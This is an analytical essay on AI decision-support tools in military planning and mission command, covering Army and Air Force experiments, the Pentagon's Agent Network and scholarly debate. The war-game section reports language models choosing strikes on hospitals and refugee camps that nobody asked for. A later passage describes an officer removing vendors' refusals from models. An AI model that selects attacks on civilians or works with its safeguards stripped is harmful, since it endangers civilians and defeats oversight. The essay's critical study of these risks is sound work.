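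The casualty results were less encouraging, because COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other systems. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the human and the other systems gave commands throughout the game. This is plausible, but because of that difference, the experiment doesn't show whether a human's fixed plan would have done better or worse than COA-GPT's.

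The test was otherwise fairly easy. The enemy's ground units held fixed positions, and its aviation flew a set patrol. The game is mostly deterministic, so 50 runs of five plans provide much less evidence than 50 plans would. The two comments gave specific tactical advice about this battle, so some of the credit for the improvement belongs to whoever thought of them. The results support using the system for a quick first draft that a competent officer then corrects, but they don't show that it can plan against an enemy who adapts.

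The Army took a later version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at different levels could direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Drawing helps because a commander can often show a boundary or an axis of attack faster than describe it. The laboratory has made the parts of the system interchangeable, so researchers can replace the underlying model. The Army published its account on 24 July, before the exercise ended, and gave no results. Its statement that the system could compress planning "from days or hours to seconds" describes an aim, and it fits the drafting of options better than the whole seven-step process.

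### The Air Force sprints at Nellis

The most quoted figures on AI planning come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watched battle managers, the airmen who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then wrote tools to help them. The Air Force ran the sprints at unclassified sites in Las Vegas with a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base.

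The first sprint took place in April 2025, according to the date on photographs in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the laboratory, said the sprint showed a sevenfold reduction in average decision time, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL, 711th*.

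In July, six company teams and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, or 100 a minute, far more than any crew could read, so the software needs a rule for selecting which ones a person sees.

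Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the sprints, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a plan might pair an infrared-guided weapon with a target under cloud, where the sensor would struggle. His ratio of ten to three is also well below 30 to one. One figure may count options for a single problem and the other options over a whole session, but the public accounts don't explain the difference.

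The famous comparison between software and human planners comes from the third sprint, in September. Seven teams, again six from industry and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on courses of action for a simulated battle, covering tasks such as planning a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. The software produced plans in under a minute, and Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same description.

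Henley's account doesn't give the number of operators, the number of plans or who rated them. The 97 per cent score would mean less than it seems to if the raters knew which plans came from software, or if the software's own constraints served as the test of validity. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, explains viability as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Software can check such limits very well, but a plan may satisfy all of them and still be poor because the enemy expects it.

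The comparison also sets the best machine against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force team, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company behind the 97 per cent result had prepared its material unusually well, putting the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative parts of the briefing. The organisers had also designed the scenario to put the operators under stress, which had no effect on the software. Stress is a fair part of the test, since staffs in war are also tired and frightened. The data preparation is a more serious problem, because a headquarters under attack would need somebody to clean the data or a tool that could work with uncleaned data.

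The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people had to announce closed airfields and delays during play. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from a model) in the third sprint. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who was sceptical at first, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and came to regard them as a good place to start.

The speed advantage is probably real, because the choice of raters could hardly explain an 18-minute gap. The quality advantage is much less certain. A stronger test would give human planners the same cleaned data, count the hours people spent cleaning it, and have experienced officers rate all the plans without knowing which ones a machine produced.

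A later sprint tested a way to avoid dependence on one supplier. The Air Force Research Laboratory built government-owned software that let competing companies' tools work through a common interface. Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the scenario changed the rules of engagement during play. This was useful because a plan can become unlawful to execute while staff are still refining it. The common interface makes it easier to replace the company behind the 97 per cent figure, but the article gives no new viability figures to show whether another company's tool would do as well.

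### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, while the Army and Air Force were still experimenting. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Suppliers include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says the agents are to recommend courses of action, and that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting.

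COA-GPT produces a plan when a user describes a mission and asks for one, whereas an agent in Agent Network scans all day and can present a commander with options nobody requested. It can therefore influence which problems the headquarters considers as well as how it solves them. Suppose an agent at the river reports an exposed enemy fuel convoy and offers three ways to attack it. Even if the colonel rejects all three, the staff will have spent ten minutes on the convoy instead of on their task, the crossing.

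The Pentagon says that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, but the launch announcement gives no error rates and doesn't explain how agents select what to bring to a commander's attention.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported two kinds of doubt. One comes from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the technology company Infosys, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it can't reliably solve a task that needs more and may produce a confident wrong answer. Routing hundreds of vehicles over two bridges could be such a task. His argument is weaker against a system in which the language model passes the routing to a conventional optimiser and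 only explains the result, so buyers should ask which part of the product does the calculation.

The other doubt concerns supervision. An intelligence security official in the department, who didn't work on Agent Network, described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A planning manual can require a staff to check an agent's output, but that is hard to do if nobody in the headquarters knows how many agents are running or who set them up.

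### Who sets the weights

Staffs often compare plans using a decision matrix. They score each plan on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. In this invented example, the brigade has two plans for the river, and a higher score is better. Under plan A, the brigade rushes the nearest crossing site, while under plan B it waits for smoke and air defence.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
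|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Protection | 1 | 3 |
| Supply | 2 | 2 |
| Total with weights 2-1-1 | 9 | 7 |
| Total with weights 1-2-1 | 7 | 9 |

With weights of 2 for speed, 1 for protection and 1 for supply, plan A gets 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 and plan B gets 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. If protection has the weight of 2 instead and speed has 1, plan A gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and plan B gets 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. The winner changes because somebody changed which criterion matters most, while the plans and their scores on each criterion stay the same.

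Plan A's total minus plan B's total is always twice the difference between the speed weight and the protection weight. Supply drops out because both plans score 2 on it. Plan A therefore wins if speed has the higher weight, plan B wins if protection does, and they tie if the two weights are equal. The matrix expresses in numbers whether the colonel would rather arrive early or lose fewer soldiers. Data about the river cannot settle that choice, because it depends on the purpose of the crossing.

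The scores also depend on judgement. If the staff give plan A a 2 for speed, the first set of weights produces a tie at 7. A weighted total can also hide a disaster, because a high speed score can offset a protection score that represents the loss of a battalion. A staff should therefore discard unacceptable plans before totalling the scores.

When staffs compare plans by hand, Army doctrine normally has the executive officer, who runs the staff, propose the criteria and weights, which the commander then adjusts. They do this during mission analysis, before there are plans to compare, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular plan. Software can disrupt this arrangement without anyone intending it. A supplier may ship default weights that a busy staff never change. A tool that learns from earlier decisions will reproduce the priorities of whoever made them, perhaps in a different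 kind of operation. A language model that simply recommends plan A may have no explicit weights for an officer to inspect.

The weights have a larger effect when software uses them to search for plans. In a hand-drawn matrix, bad weights put the wrong plan first, but the colonel can still see the other one. An optimiser that weights speed twice as heavily as protection may never generate plan B. The StarCraft test also had weights, since it treated losing a unit as exactly offset by destroying an enemy unit. A general short of trained crews would give more weight to friendly losses.

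Doctrine for these tools should therefore specify who sets the weights and when. A suitable rule would require the commander to approve the criteria and weights before the software generates or ranks plans, and the staff to record any later change. The display should also show how much a weight must change before another plan ranks first. In the river example, the colonel would see that the recommendation depends on a single preference and could decide whether that preference is right for that night.

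### Whether the options are different enough

A staff gains little from ten plans if all of them send the main force over the same bridge. The Army requires plans to be distinguishable to prevent this, but a language model could make the problem worse by repeatedly proposing the kind of plan most common in its training data. An opponent with access to a similar model might also guess what the staff's model tends to recommend.

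None of the Army or Air Force tests shows whether a model would offer a commander real alternatives. COA-GPT's standing prompt requires each plan to differ significantly from the others, but in the published experiment Goecks and Waytowich asked for one plan at a time. They attribute the spread in the system's scores to variety among the plans, so the model wasn't just repeating itself. However, one badly placed unit can give two otherwise similar plans different scores, so the spread doesn't show that the plans were real alternatives.

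The Air Force's large counts have a similar weakness. Three hundred answers to a weapon-matching problem could include many pairs that differ only in which tanker refuels the same bomber. Ohlund argues for quantity because a bomber can approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance, and because keeping many options open helps when the situation changes. That is a good reason to generate many plans, provided the software groups them by the choices a commander cares about. For the river, these would be the crossing site, the hour, the main effort and whether to use deception. Counting the different combinations of these choices among the plans would measure variety much better than counting the plans themselves.

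### War games and unlawful options

Researchers who study language models in simulated crises worry that the models will act in ways that trained officers would not. There is some evidence of this at the tactical level. COA-GPT came close to a human expert's score in StarCraft but lost more of its own units, and the Air Force's software proposed weapon pairings that didn't account for cloud. Human experts make mistakes too, as the 48 per cent figure for their plans suggests, but an officer may not think to check for the kinds of mistakes a machine makes.

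Drinkall tested whether models would choose unlawful attacks. He ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each run, one model played six invented countries through 14 turns of an air conflict. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

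All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs. LLaMA 3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. A run allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time if its countries used their full allowance. Even that rate is appalling for attacks on targets such as hospitals. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly between models, but not between the regions in which Drinkall set the crisis.

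Harm also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, based on three past attacks on similar places. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. For agents that work through a long series of steps, a check at the start may therefore miss behaviour that appears later.

The study shows that a general-purpose model may select an attack on civilians that its user never asked for, and that models differ enough for the choice of supplier to affect the risk. It doesn't predict how often a military planning tool would suggest a war crime. The menu offered attacks on hospitals by name, which no sensible staff tool would do. The models played governments rather than assisting a brigade, and no lawyer or commander reviewed their choices. They were also general-purpose products that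 their makers have since replaced, and Drinkall doesn't claim that his results carry over to systems adapted for military use. No human teams played the same crises, so the study can't show that officers would have chosen better.

Machine-generated plans should therefore pass a legal check before the staff compares them. If an unlawful plan scores high for speed in the comparison matrix, the staff may start adjusting it when they should reject it. Software can enforce simple limits, such as a list of protected sites, but a lawyer still has to judge the legality of a strike on a bridge that carries both ammunition and refugees. That judgment takes longer than generating the plan.

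### How small a staff can be

Each section of a military staff handles part of the information from a battle and passes on a judgement. A War on the Rocks article argues that AI now does much of the work for which armies created this division of labour, so headquarters should shrink. The cuts would mainly affect staff who collect data, prepare briefings and maintain running estimates. Most of the officers who coordinate the work, question it and take responsibility for it would stay.

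Smaller headquarters would be harder to find and destroy because they need fewer vehicles and radios, emit fewer signals and can move more often. This matters when drones and long-range weapons are used to target command posts. Smaller headquarters may also coordinate more easily. A headquarters with 6 sections has 15 pairs that might need to coordinate their work, while one with 12 sections has 66. Each new specialty, such as cyber or space, adds knowledge but requires more coordination. Giving each section an AI assistant while keeping the old structure would leave the number of pairs unchanged.

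War on the Rocks also presents the case against cutting headquarters staff too far. Officers who didn't build a plan may trust it because it reads well, and better models may make a weak assumption harder to notice. The risk of automation bias grows if few people remain to disagree. An enemy could exploit this by feeding the headquarters decoys and false signals, without breaking into its software. Spare staff also help a headquarters keep working if a section chief is killed or a network is lost. A staff that has stopped practising without the machine may be unable to plan when the connection fails.

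Such failures are most likely close to the fighting, where the Army's command posts also have the most to gain from becoming smaller. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, told Heininger that storage and computing power hardly limit AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

A further difficulty with the plan to keep the experts and cut the people who produce information is that junior officers often become experts by producing information. A captain who has spent two years working out fuel consumption can tell at a glance when a machine's timetable is impossible. If software takes over the captain's job, the Army will have to develop that instinct in its officers some other way. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends planning exercises with simulations and compulsory pauses for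 reflection, so that officers learn to use AI analysis without giving up independent judgement. Such exercises could replace some of the lost experience, though the time they take would use up part of the savings.

There is little direct evidence on how small a staff can safely become. The Nellis sprints measured how fast people and software produced options, but didn't test whether a reduced headquarters could run a battle for a week. War on the Rocks proposes turning one headquarters into a testbed for different staff designs, which seems a better start than cutting posts across the force. The test should include corrupted data, staff casualties and several hours without a network, and compare the smaller staff with a full one that has the same software. Until someone runs it, a cautious rule would be to keep enough planners to produce one workable plan by hand in the time available. The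 Army Research Laboratory intends to use COA-GPT to study how generative AI changes planning staffs' duties and which skills planners will need most.

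## Commander's intent and independent judgement

A plan begins to go out of date as soon as the colonel signs it, so mission command relies on the battalions to adjust it. AI tools can now affect every step of this process. Soldiers and scholars disagree about whether the tools help junior leaders use their own judgement, discourage them from using it, or are a new kind of subordinate that needs its own orders.

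### From the order to the report

Delegation starts with the commander's intent. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) requires each commander's intent to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, so a company captain should know what both her battalion commander and the brigade's colonel want. The intent may list key tasks, such as ground the force must control. Commanders give each task a purpose, which helps subordinates see when it is no longer worth doing. The Army prefers commanders to deliver the intent face to face so that subordinates can ask what a phrase means.

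The manual's example is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the resources behind it, and left him free to do it "in your own way". He also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week, restating the purpose in his own words and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. The reply let Grant check, before the campaign began, that Sherman had understood him.

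Once the operation starts, subordinates compare what they see with what the plan assumed. Disciplined initiative means they must depart from the plan if it no longer serves the operation's purpose. They report the change because other units are still relying on the old plan and the commander may be able to send help. Where possible, the U.S. Army wants them to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it, so a company doesn't have to wait for a slow headquarters to answer.

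Software can alter each of these steps. A language model can draft the intent, but it may remove the unusual phrase that showed what the commander cared about most. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, let others write his orders but always drafted the intention himself. Filters and classifiers affect how subordinates understand the situation because they determine what appears on the screen. When the plan fails, an officer may have to reject a software recommendation as well as depart from an order. Trackers also change reporting, because they can show the colonel that a company has turned off its route before the captain has called. They don't show why it turned, and a colonel who sees only the movement may order the company back.

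### The bridge and the ford

Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by 06:00. She arrives at 02:15 and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge, but a ford upstream is open.

If "cross by 06:00" means that the brigade's first 60 vehicles must reach the far bank by then, they could have started at 05:00 using the bridge, which would have carried 60 an hour. The ford can take only 20 an hour, so they must start by 03:00. Engineers need half an hour to check the depth and the banks. If the captain waits for permission before sending them, she needs it by 02:30, but if she sends them while she calls the brigade, the colonel has until 03:00 to object. Because she knows the purpose, she sends the engineers, reports the change and moves her company to secure the ford.

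Software given only the objective "seize the bridge" could fail in several ways. A route planner might lead the company to the ruined bridge, where a tracking program would mark the objective as taken. Another program might report that the mission had failed and stop. A language model might infer that the brigade wanted to cross and suggest the ford. That inference could be wrong, because the same order would fit if the colonel wanted to stop the enemy from retreating over the bridge. In that case, the captain should now block the ford instead of opening it.

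A captain told only to seize the bridge would face the same problem. Comparing an informed officer with uninformed software therefore shows the value of knowing the purpose, but gives little evidence about whether people understand purposes better than machines. A fairer test would be to give both the purpose, add something the commander didn't foresee, such as refugees sheltering at the ford, and see which reconsidered the plan.

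### Distilled information for junior leaders

Matei and Reed argue that AI can strengthen mission command. Junior leaders have to decide quickly, and research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis suggests that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse. AI can organise the mass of reports from the field, which Matei and Reed call condensation, and send a short, relevant selection back down, which they call distillation. A lieutenant with the right few facts can then act sooner and with less help from headquarters.

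The paper opens with a scene near Bakhmut in which a Ukrainian captain sees an alert about a suspected armoured column three kilometres away. He requests a strike without going through the full video feeds, while analysts at headquarters keep studying the wider battle. The scene explains the idea well, but it doesn't show how often such alerts are wrong or how often the filter hides something important.

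The argument is weakest where it infers more independence from less information. Somebody has to decide what is relevant to the captain at the river. If the software treats the bridge as her objective, it may leave the ford off her screen, and she will have a clear display that doesn't help her. The software could filter information by the colonel's purpose instead of the plan, but somebody would have to enter that purpose. She should also be able to open the unfiltered feed, and should have practised doing so.

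Matei and Reed acknowledge that better data could tempt senior commanders to micromanage tactical decisions. They propose integrating AI carefully, with more information going up the chain of command than coming down. But the information going up makes micromanagement possible. Someone would also have to limit when senior commanders may step in, which is a matter for commanders more than for software designers.

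### Seniors who see everything, software that everyone shares

The case that AI weakens mission command rests partly on the temptation for senior officers to micromanage. According to *From Reliability to Fit*, the Army's Next Generation Command and Control is meant to give headquarters a continuous, integrated picture of operations. A colonel who can watch a company may start directing it, and its captain, expecting to be corrected, may start waiting for instructions.

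Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, point out that senior leaders have been able to intervene in tactical targeting for several decades, so AI adds to an existing temptation. In some headquarters AI might reduce that temptation, because a colonel who can see that a company is on schedule has less reason to interrupt its captain. Much depends on habit and on which decisions the colonel has agreed to leave to the captain. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that senior commanders with this much data must reconsider how they distribute authority. A brigade could, for example, let its headquarters watch freely but intervene only for reasons specified beforehand, such as danger to a neighbouring unit.

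The other part of the case concerns uniformity. In the Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*, Theo Lipsky, a US Army captain who teaches at West Point, argues that leaders close to the fighting notice small things that distant headquarters miss. Mission command exists partly to make use of their ingenuity. If they all consult the same model, he argues, the army has centralised its thinking in that model, even though senior commanders have not taken back any authority.

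Lipsky takes his title from Leo Tolstoy, who served as an artillery officer at Sevastopol and later portrayed generals as seeing patterns in battle that weren't there. Lipsky thinks AI models have the same fault, because they extend old patterns to new situations and give confident answers based on little evidence.

Captains who use the same model may still get different answers, because they will describe different ground and different enemies to it. Shared doctrine also makes officers think alike, and armies want it to. Lipsky offers an argument about uniformity but no measurement of it. An army could measure it cheaply by giving forty captains the same tactical problem, letting half use the assistant, and counting how many different plans each group produced. Experienced officers would also have to rate the plans, because it matters less if captains converge on a good plan than on a poor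 one.

Lipsky also worries that a young lieutenant will defer to a machine whose makers speak of superintelligence. He wants officers to learn to write plans without AI before they use it, and to requalify throughout their careers. He proposes exercises in which units deliberately use faulty models, much as George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell gave students bad maps at the US Infantry School between the world wars. Such exercises would be cheap, and would show how often leaders notice that a model's output doesn't match conditions on the battlefield. His proposal to give AI only a small role in tactical planning is harder to accept, given how quickly experimental tools have produced usable first drafts.

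### Detailed command before AI

Both sides may be arguing about something many armies never had, since armies professed mission command while practising detailed command long before they bought AI. War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, reported that students there had identified overly bureaucratic processes in garrison (a unit's home base) as an obstacle to mission command. A captain who needs several signatures to change a training schedule is unlikely to abandon a bridge on her own authority. General Townsend and two other officers made the same complaint about garrison in April 2019, and Jensen and Kwon note that early critics of the Army's revival of mission command also blamed bureaucratic training there.

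This objection makes it harder to blame AI for timid captains, since they may have been timid already. It also weakens the optimistic case, because better information won't make captains bolder if their colonel punishes every departure from the plan. To measure what AI changes, an army would have to record, before introducing the tools, how often subordinates departed from plans in exercises, how often they asked first, and how their superiors reacted.

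Organisational changes are a poor substitute for such records. The US Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026. *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026) reported that the centre's staff and functions were moving to another part of the Army's Combined Arms Command as part of a wider reorganisation, so the closure alone is not good evidence of a retreat from mission command.

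### Cheaper prediction, more valuable judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay take their argument from economics. They define prediction as using available data to fill in missing information, and judgement as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, software can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

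Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make human judgement more important in war. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread increases sales of butter. Similarly, machine learning makes prediction easier, so armies will make more predictions, and each one needs somebody to decide what matters and what to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay's later paper, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), treats good data as another complement that becomes more valuable, and warns that armies may lack both good data and judgement in wartime.

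Software might predict that three of the 60 vehicles will stall at the ford. Whether to accept that loss is a judgement that depends on what the brigade has to do on the far bank and how important it is to arrive by 06:00.

The theory also explains why AI might centralise some decisions and decentralise others. If a commander can specify in advance what to do in each case, one judgement can govern thousands of machine actions, and authority moves upwards. When the cases vary too much for that, people closer to the action have to judge each prediction, so authority moves down to them. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks in a similar way to medical diagnoses, some of which lead straight to a standard treatment while others, such as diabetes, require a doctor to consider the particular patient.

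| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when it causes targeting errors |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A brigade could automate routine fuel deliveries and still let a captain choose where to cross a river. Her choice may affect the deliveries, since an automatic delivery to the old bridge would have to stop if she chose the ford.

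Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an intelligent enemy to also attack judgement by poisoning data, using tactics unlike past ones, and presenting targets that raise difficult moral questions. It may also try to divide allies or turn public opinion against the war. When more people exercise judgement, more of them can delay or block a decision. For these reasons, Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although many other writers expect it to make them faster.

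One reply is that prediction and judgement don't stay separate in practice. A commentary published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the line between them will increasingly blur. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that decision-support tools can also narrow the options a commander perceives, leaving the commander only nominally in charge. The brigade's ranked crossing plans are an example, since the ranking already includes somebody's choice of weights.

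This reply limits what follows from the economic argument but doesn't refute it. Judgement can become more valuable without people getting more opportunity to use it, as with the officer who approves forty target nominations in an hour. Goldfarb and Lindsay give armies a reason to invest in education and experienced staff, but armies may decide to save the money.

Software trained on hundreds of the colonel's decisions might also learn to predict his judgements. It could estimate whether he would accept three stalled vehicles, but probably not once the purpose of the operation had changed. Johnson likewise argues in *Automating the OODA* that command in complex and uncertain conditions takes much more than abundant data and reasoning from past cases.

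Lacey (2026) takes a far more extreme view in *Humanity's Last Order*, arguing that AI will entirely control at least the most crucial early battles of future wars, and that any force that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. He still thinks military professionals must understand war deeply, and he treats the commander's intent as decisive. His forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 even on a cautious timetable. If he is right, human judgement will still matter, but people will have to exercise it before the fighting starts. That would concentrate authority at the top, by Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning.

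### Commanding machines as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues that armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates. He reasons that agents can now carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions and can receive a commander's intent. A good subordinate also keeps working within that intent when cut off from the commander, and he thinks agents can learn to do this. He concludes that commanders should find out what each agent can do, give it a purpose and limits, and trust it more as it performs well. Responsibility stays with the commander, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind.

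Much of Nichols's evidence comes from a hobby system in his basement, where six graphics cards and a stack of small computers run dozens of agents that look for underpriced AI hardware to buy. He admits that nobody else audits the system and that it doesn't translate to combat. His evidence suggests that a skilled enthusiast can direct many agents at a commercial task when failure costs only his own money.

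He also cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that point to a weakness in the comparison with human subordinates. In all six attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, yet it failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who sees a sergeant do something difficult can usually assume that the sergeant can do easier versions of it. A commander can't assume this about an agent and would have to test it on each kind of task. Nichols recommends qualifying agents this way. He also warns that agents running on the same model can all fail in the same way, whereas one soldier's poor performance doesn't affect many others.

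Refusal is another difficulty. Nichols removes the refusals that suppliers build into his models, then retests the models. He suggests that military engineers could do the same, train the models on the law of war and submit them for certification. A human subordinate has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, so certification would need to test whether the agent still refuses such orders. Nichols proposes year-long pilots in which each unit would have ten people and a larger number of agents, but he would not let them use lethal force.

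Commanders need to write their intent more explicitly for AI agents, whether or not the agents deserve the name "subordinate". Jensen and Kwon suggest that a soldier could give a machine the objective, the wider purpose, the limits and the soldier's preferences. The machine could reply with an estimate of whether the mission is feasible, which would do some of what Sherman's letter to Grant did. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that this should happen early, with commanders' preferences built into the software. Algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time of the final decision, but requiring approval for every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

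For the bridge, the colonel's intent might read like this:

- Purpose: Get the first 60 vehicles to the far bank by 06:00 so that they can cut the enemy's road before the enemy withdraws. The bridge is one way across, and any crossing that meets the deadline will do.
- Limits: Stay north of the boundary with the next brigade. Do not fire on the village beside the bridge. Software may redirect reconnaissance drones and draft timetables, but it may not send orders to units or open fire.
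- Conditions for asking: Call the colonel if fewer than 60 vehicles can cross in time, if the new crossing needs another unit's engineers, or if there are civilians within 300 metres of it. If no answer comes within 15 minutes, the captain decides within the limits. The software keeps watching and reporting, and waits for her decision.

The captain could have worked out some of this herself, but software needs more of it in writing, with figures in place of words such as "near". The ban on opening fire should also be enforced by denying the software access to weapons, in case the model misreads the written order.

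No list of conditions will cover everything. The ford might be shallow enough but lead into a field that turns to mud after ten vehicles. Telling software to flag "anything unusual" helps only if it can detect what is unusual, so testers should try it on situations that the intent's writers hadn't considered. But if every test adds a new limit, the list could grow long enough to put the captain back under detailed command. The colonel could give her a short version and the software a longer one, provided somebody checks that the two versions agree.

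### Who has to explain

A leader may depart from some kinds of guidance more freely than others. She can reject a software recommendation without disobeying anyone, because it has no authority of its own. She may depart from an order when it no longer serves the commander's intent and she can't get an answer from above in time. She should be more cautious about departing from procedures that keep friendly units from colliding or shelling each other, because the other units will assume she is following them. The commander's intent never permits her to break the law or exceed the rules of engagement, and she must reject any recommendation that would have her do either.

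Armed forces usually ask anyone who departs from orders to explain. Under *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of US Navy regulations, a commanding officer who departs from orders "does so upon his or her own responsibility" and must report the circumstances immediately. This makes sense for orders, because the superior who issued them needs to know that the plan has changed.

Applying the same rule to software would bias officers towards accepting its output, because they would have to justify rejecting a recommendation but could accept even a bad one without explanation. A chapter in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that leaders may use machine outputs as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and approval procedures can make violence feel technically authorised, so leaders no longer feel that they chose it.

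The US Army's field regulations of 1941 warned that inaction and neglected opportunities would bring more severe censure than a mistaken judgement. By that standard, a captain who follows the software's instruction to wait at the ruined bridge has at least as much to explain as one who leaves for the ford.

A reasonable rule would require officers to explain briefly why they accepted or rejected a software recommendation when the consequences are serious. Those who accept it would say what supported it besides the software's own output, and those who reject it would say what the software omitted or got wrong. Officers should not have to explain routine decisions, such as the order of vehicles in a convoy, or they will start copying the same sentence into every box.

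### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol and refused to report the attack as confirmed. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches, according to Arab News.

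Petrov judged the alert by asking what purpose a first strike would serve, much as the captain asks why the brigade wants the bridge. He also knew that accepting the alert would have been easier, and told the BBC thirty years later that if he had sent the report up the chain, "nobody would have said a word against it".

Arab News credits him with preventing a nuclear strike, but no one can know whether he did, because his superiors might also have doubted an attack with five missiles. The case does show that a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge the machine lacks, and that an army loses this protection if it leaves nobody able to object.

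The Petrov case can't show that people are generally better judges than warning systems. An officer who dismissed every alert without thinking would have made the same choice that night. If a system gave 100 alerts and 99 were false, that officer would be right 99 times and miss the only real attack. To tell good judgement from habitual disbelief, researchers need to see how officers respond to real threats as well as false ones. They would have to rely on simulations, since they have no real nuclear attacks to study. They would also need to count officers who overrode correct warnings, whose stories are less likely to become famous.

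Petrov's reasoning had a weakness, because an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could have begun with one. His remark that "they were lucky it was me on shift" suggests that he thought a colleague might have confirmed the alert. A warning centre shouldn't depend on who is on duty. Its procedure could let any officer report an alert as doubtful and explain why, so that expressing doubt wouldn't break protocol.

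### When communications fail

If jamming cuts a captain off from her colonel, she has more authority to act on her own, because nobody else can adjust the plan for her. Giving software more authority in the same situation is more controversial. Nichols wants agents that can continue to act within the commander's intent and that units run on their own computers. A model in a distant data centre is useless to a unit once the enemy cuts the link, and the unit could lose access even sooner in a dispute with the supplier.

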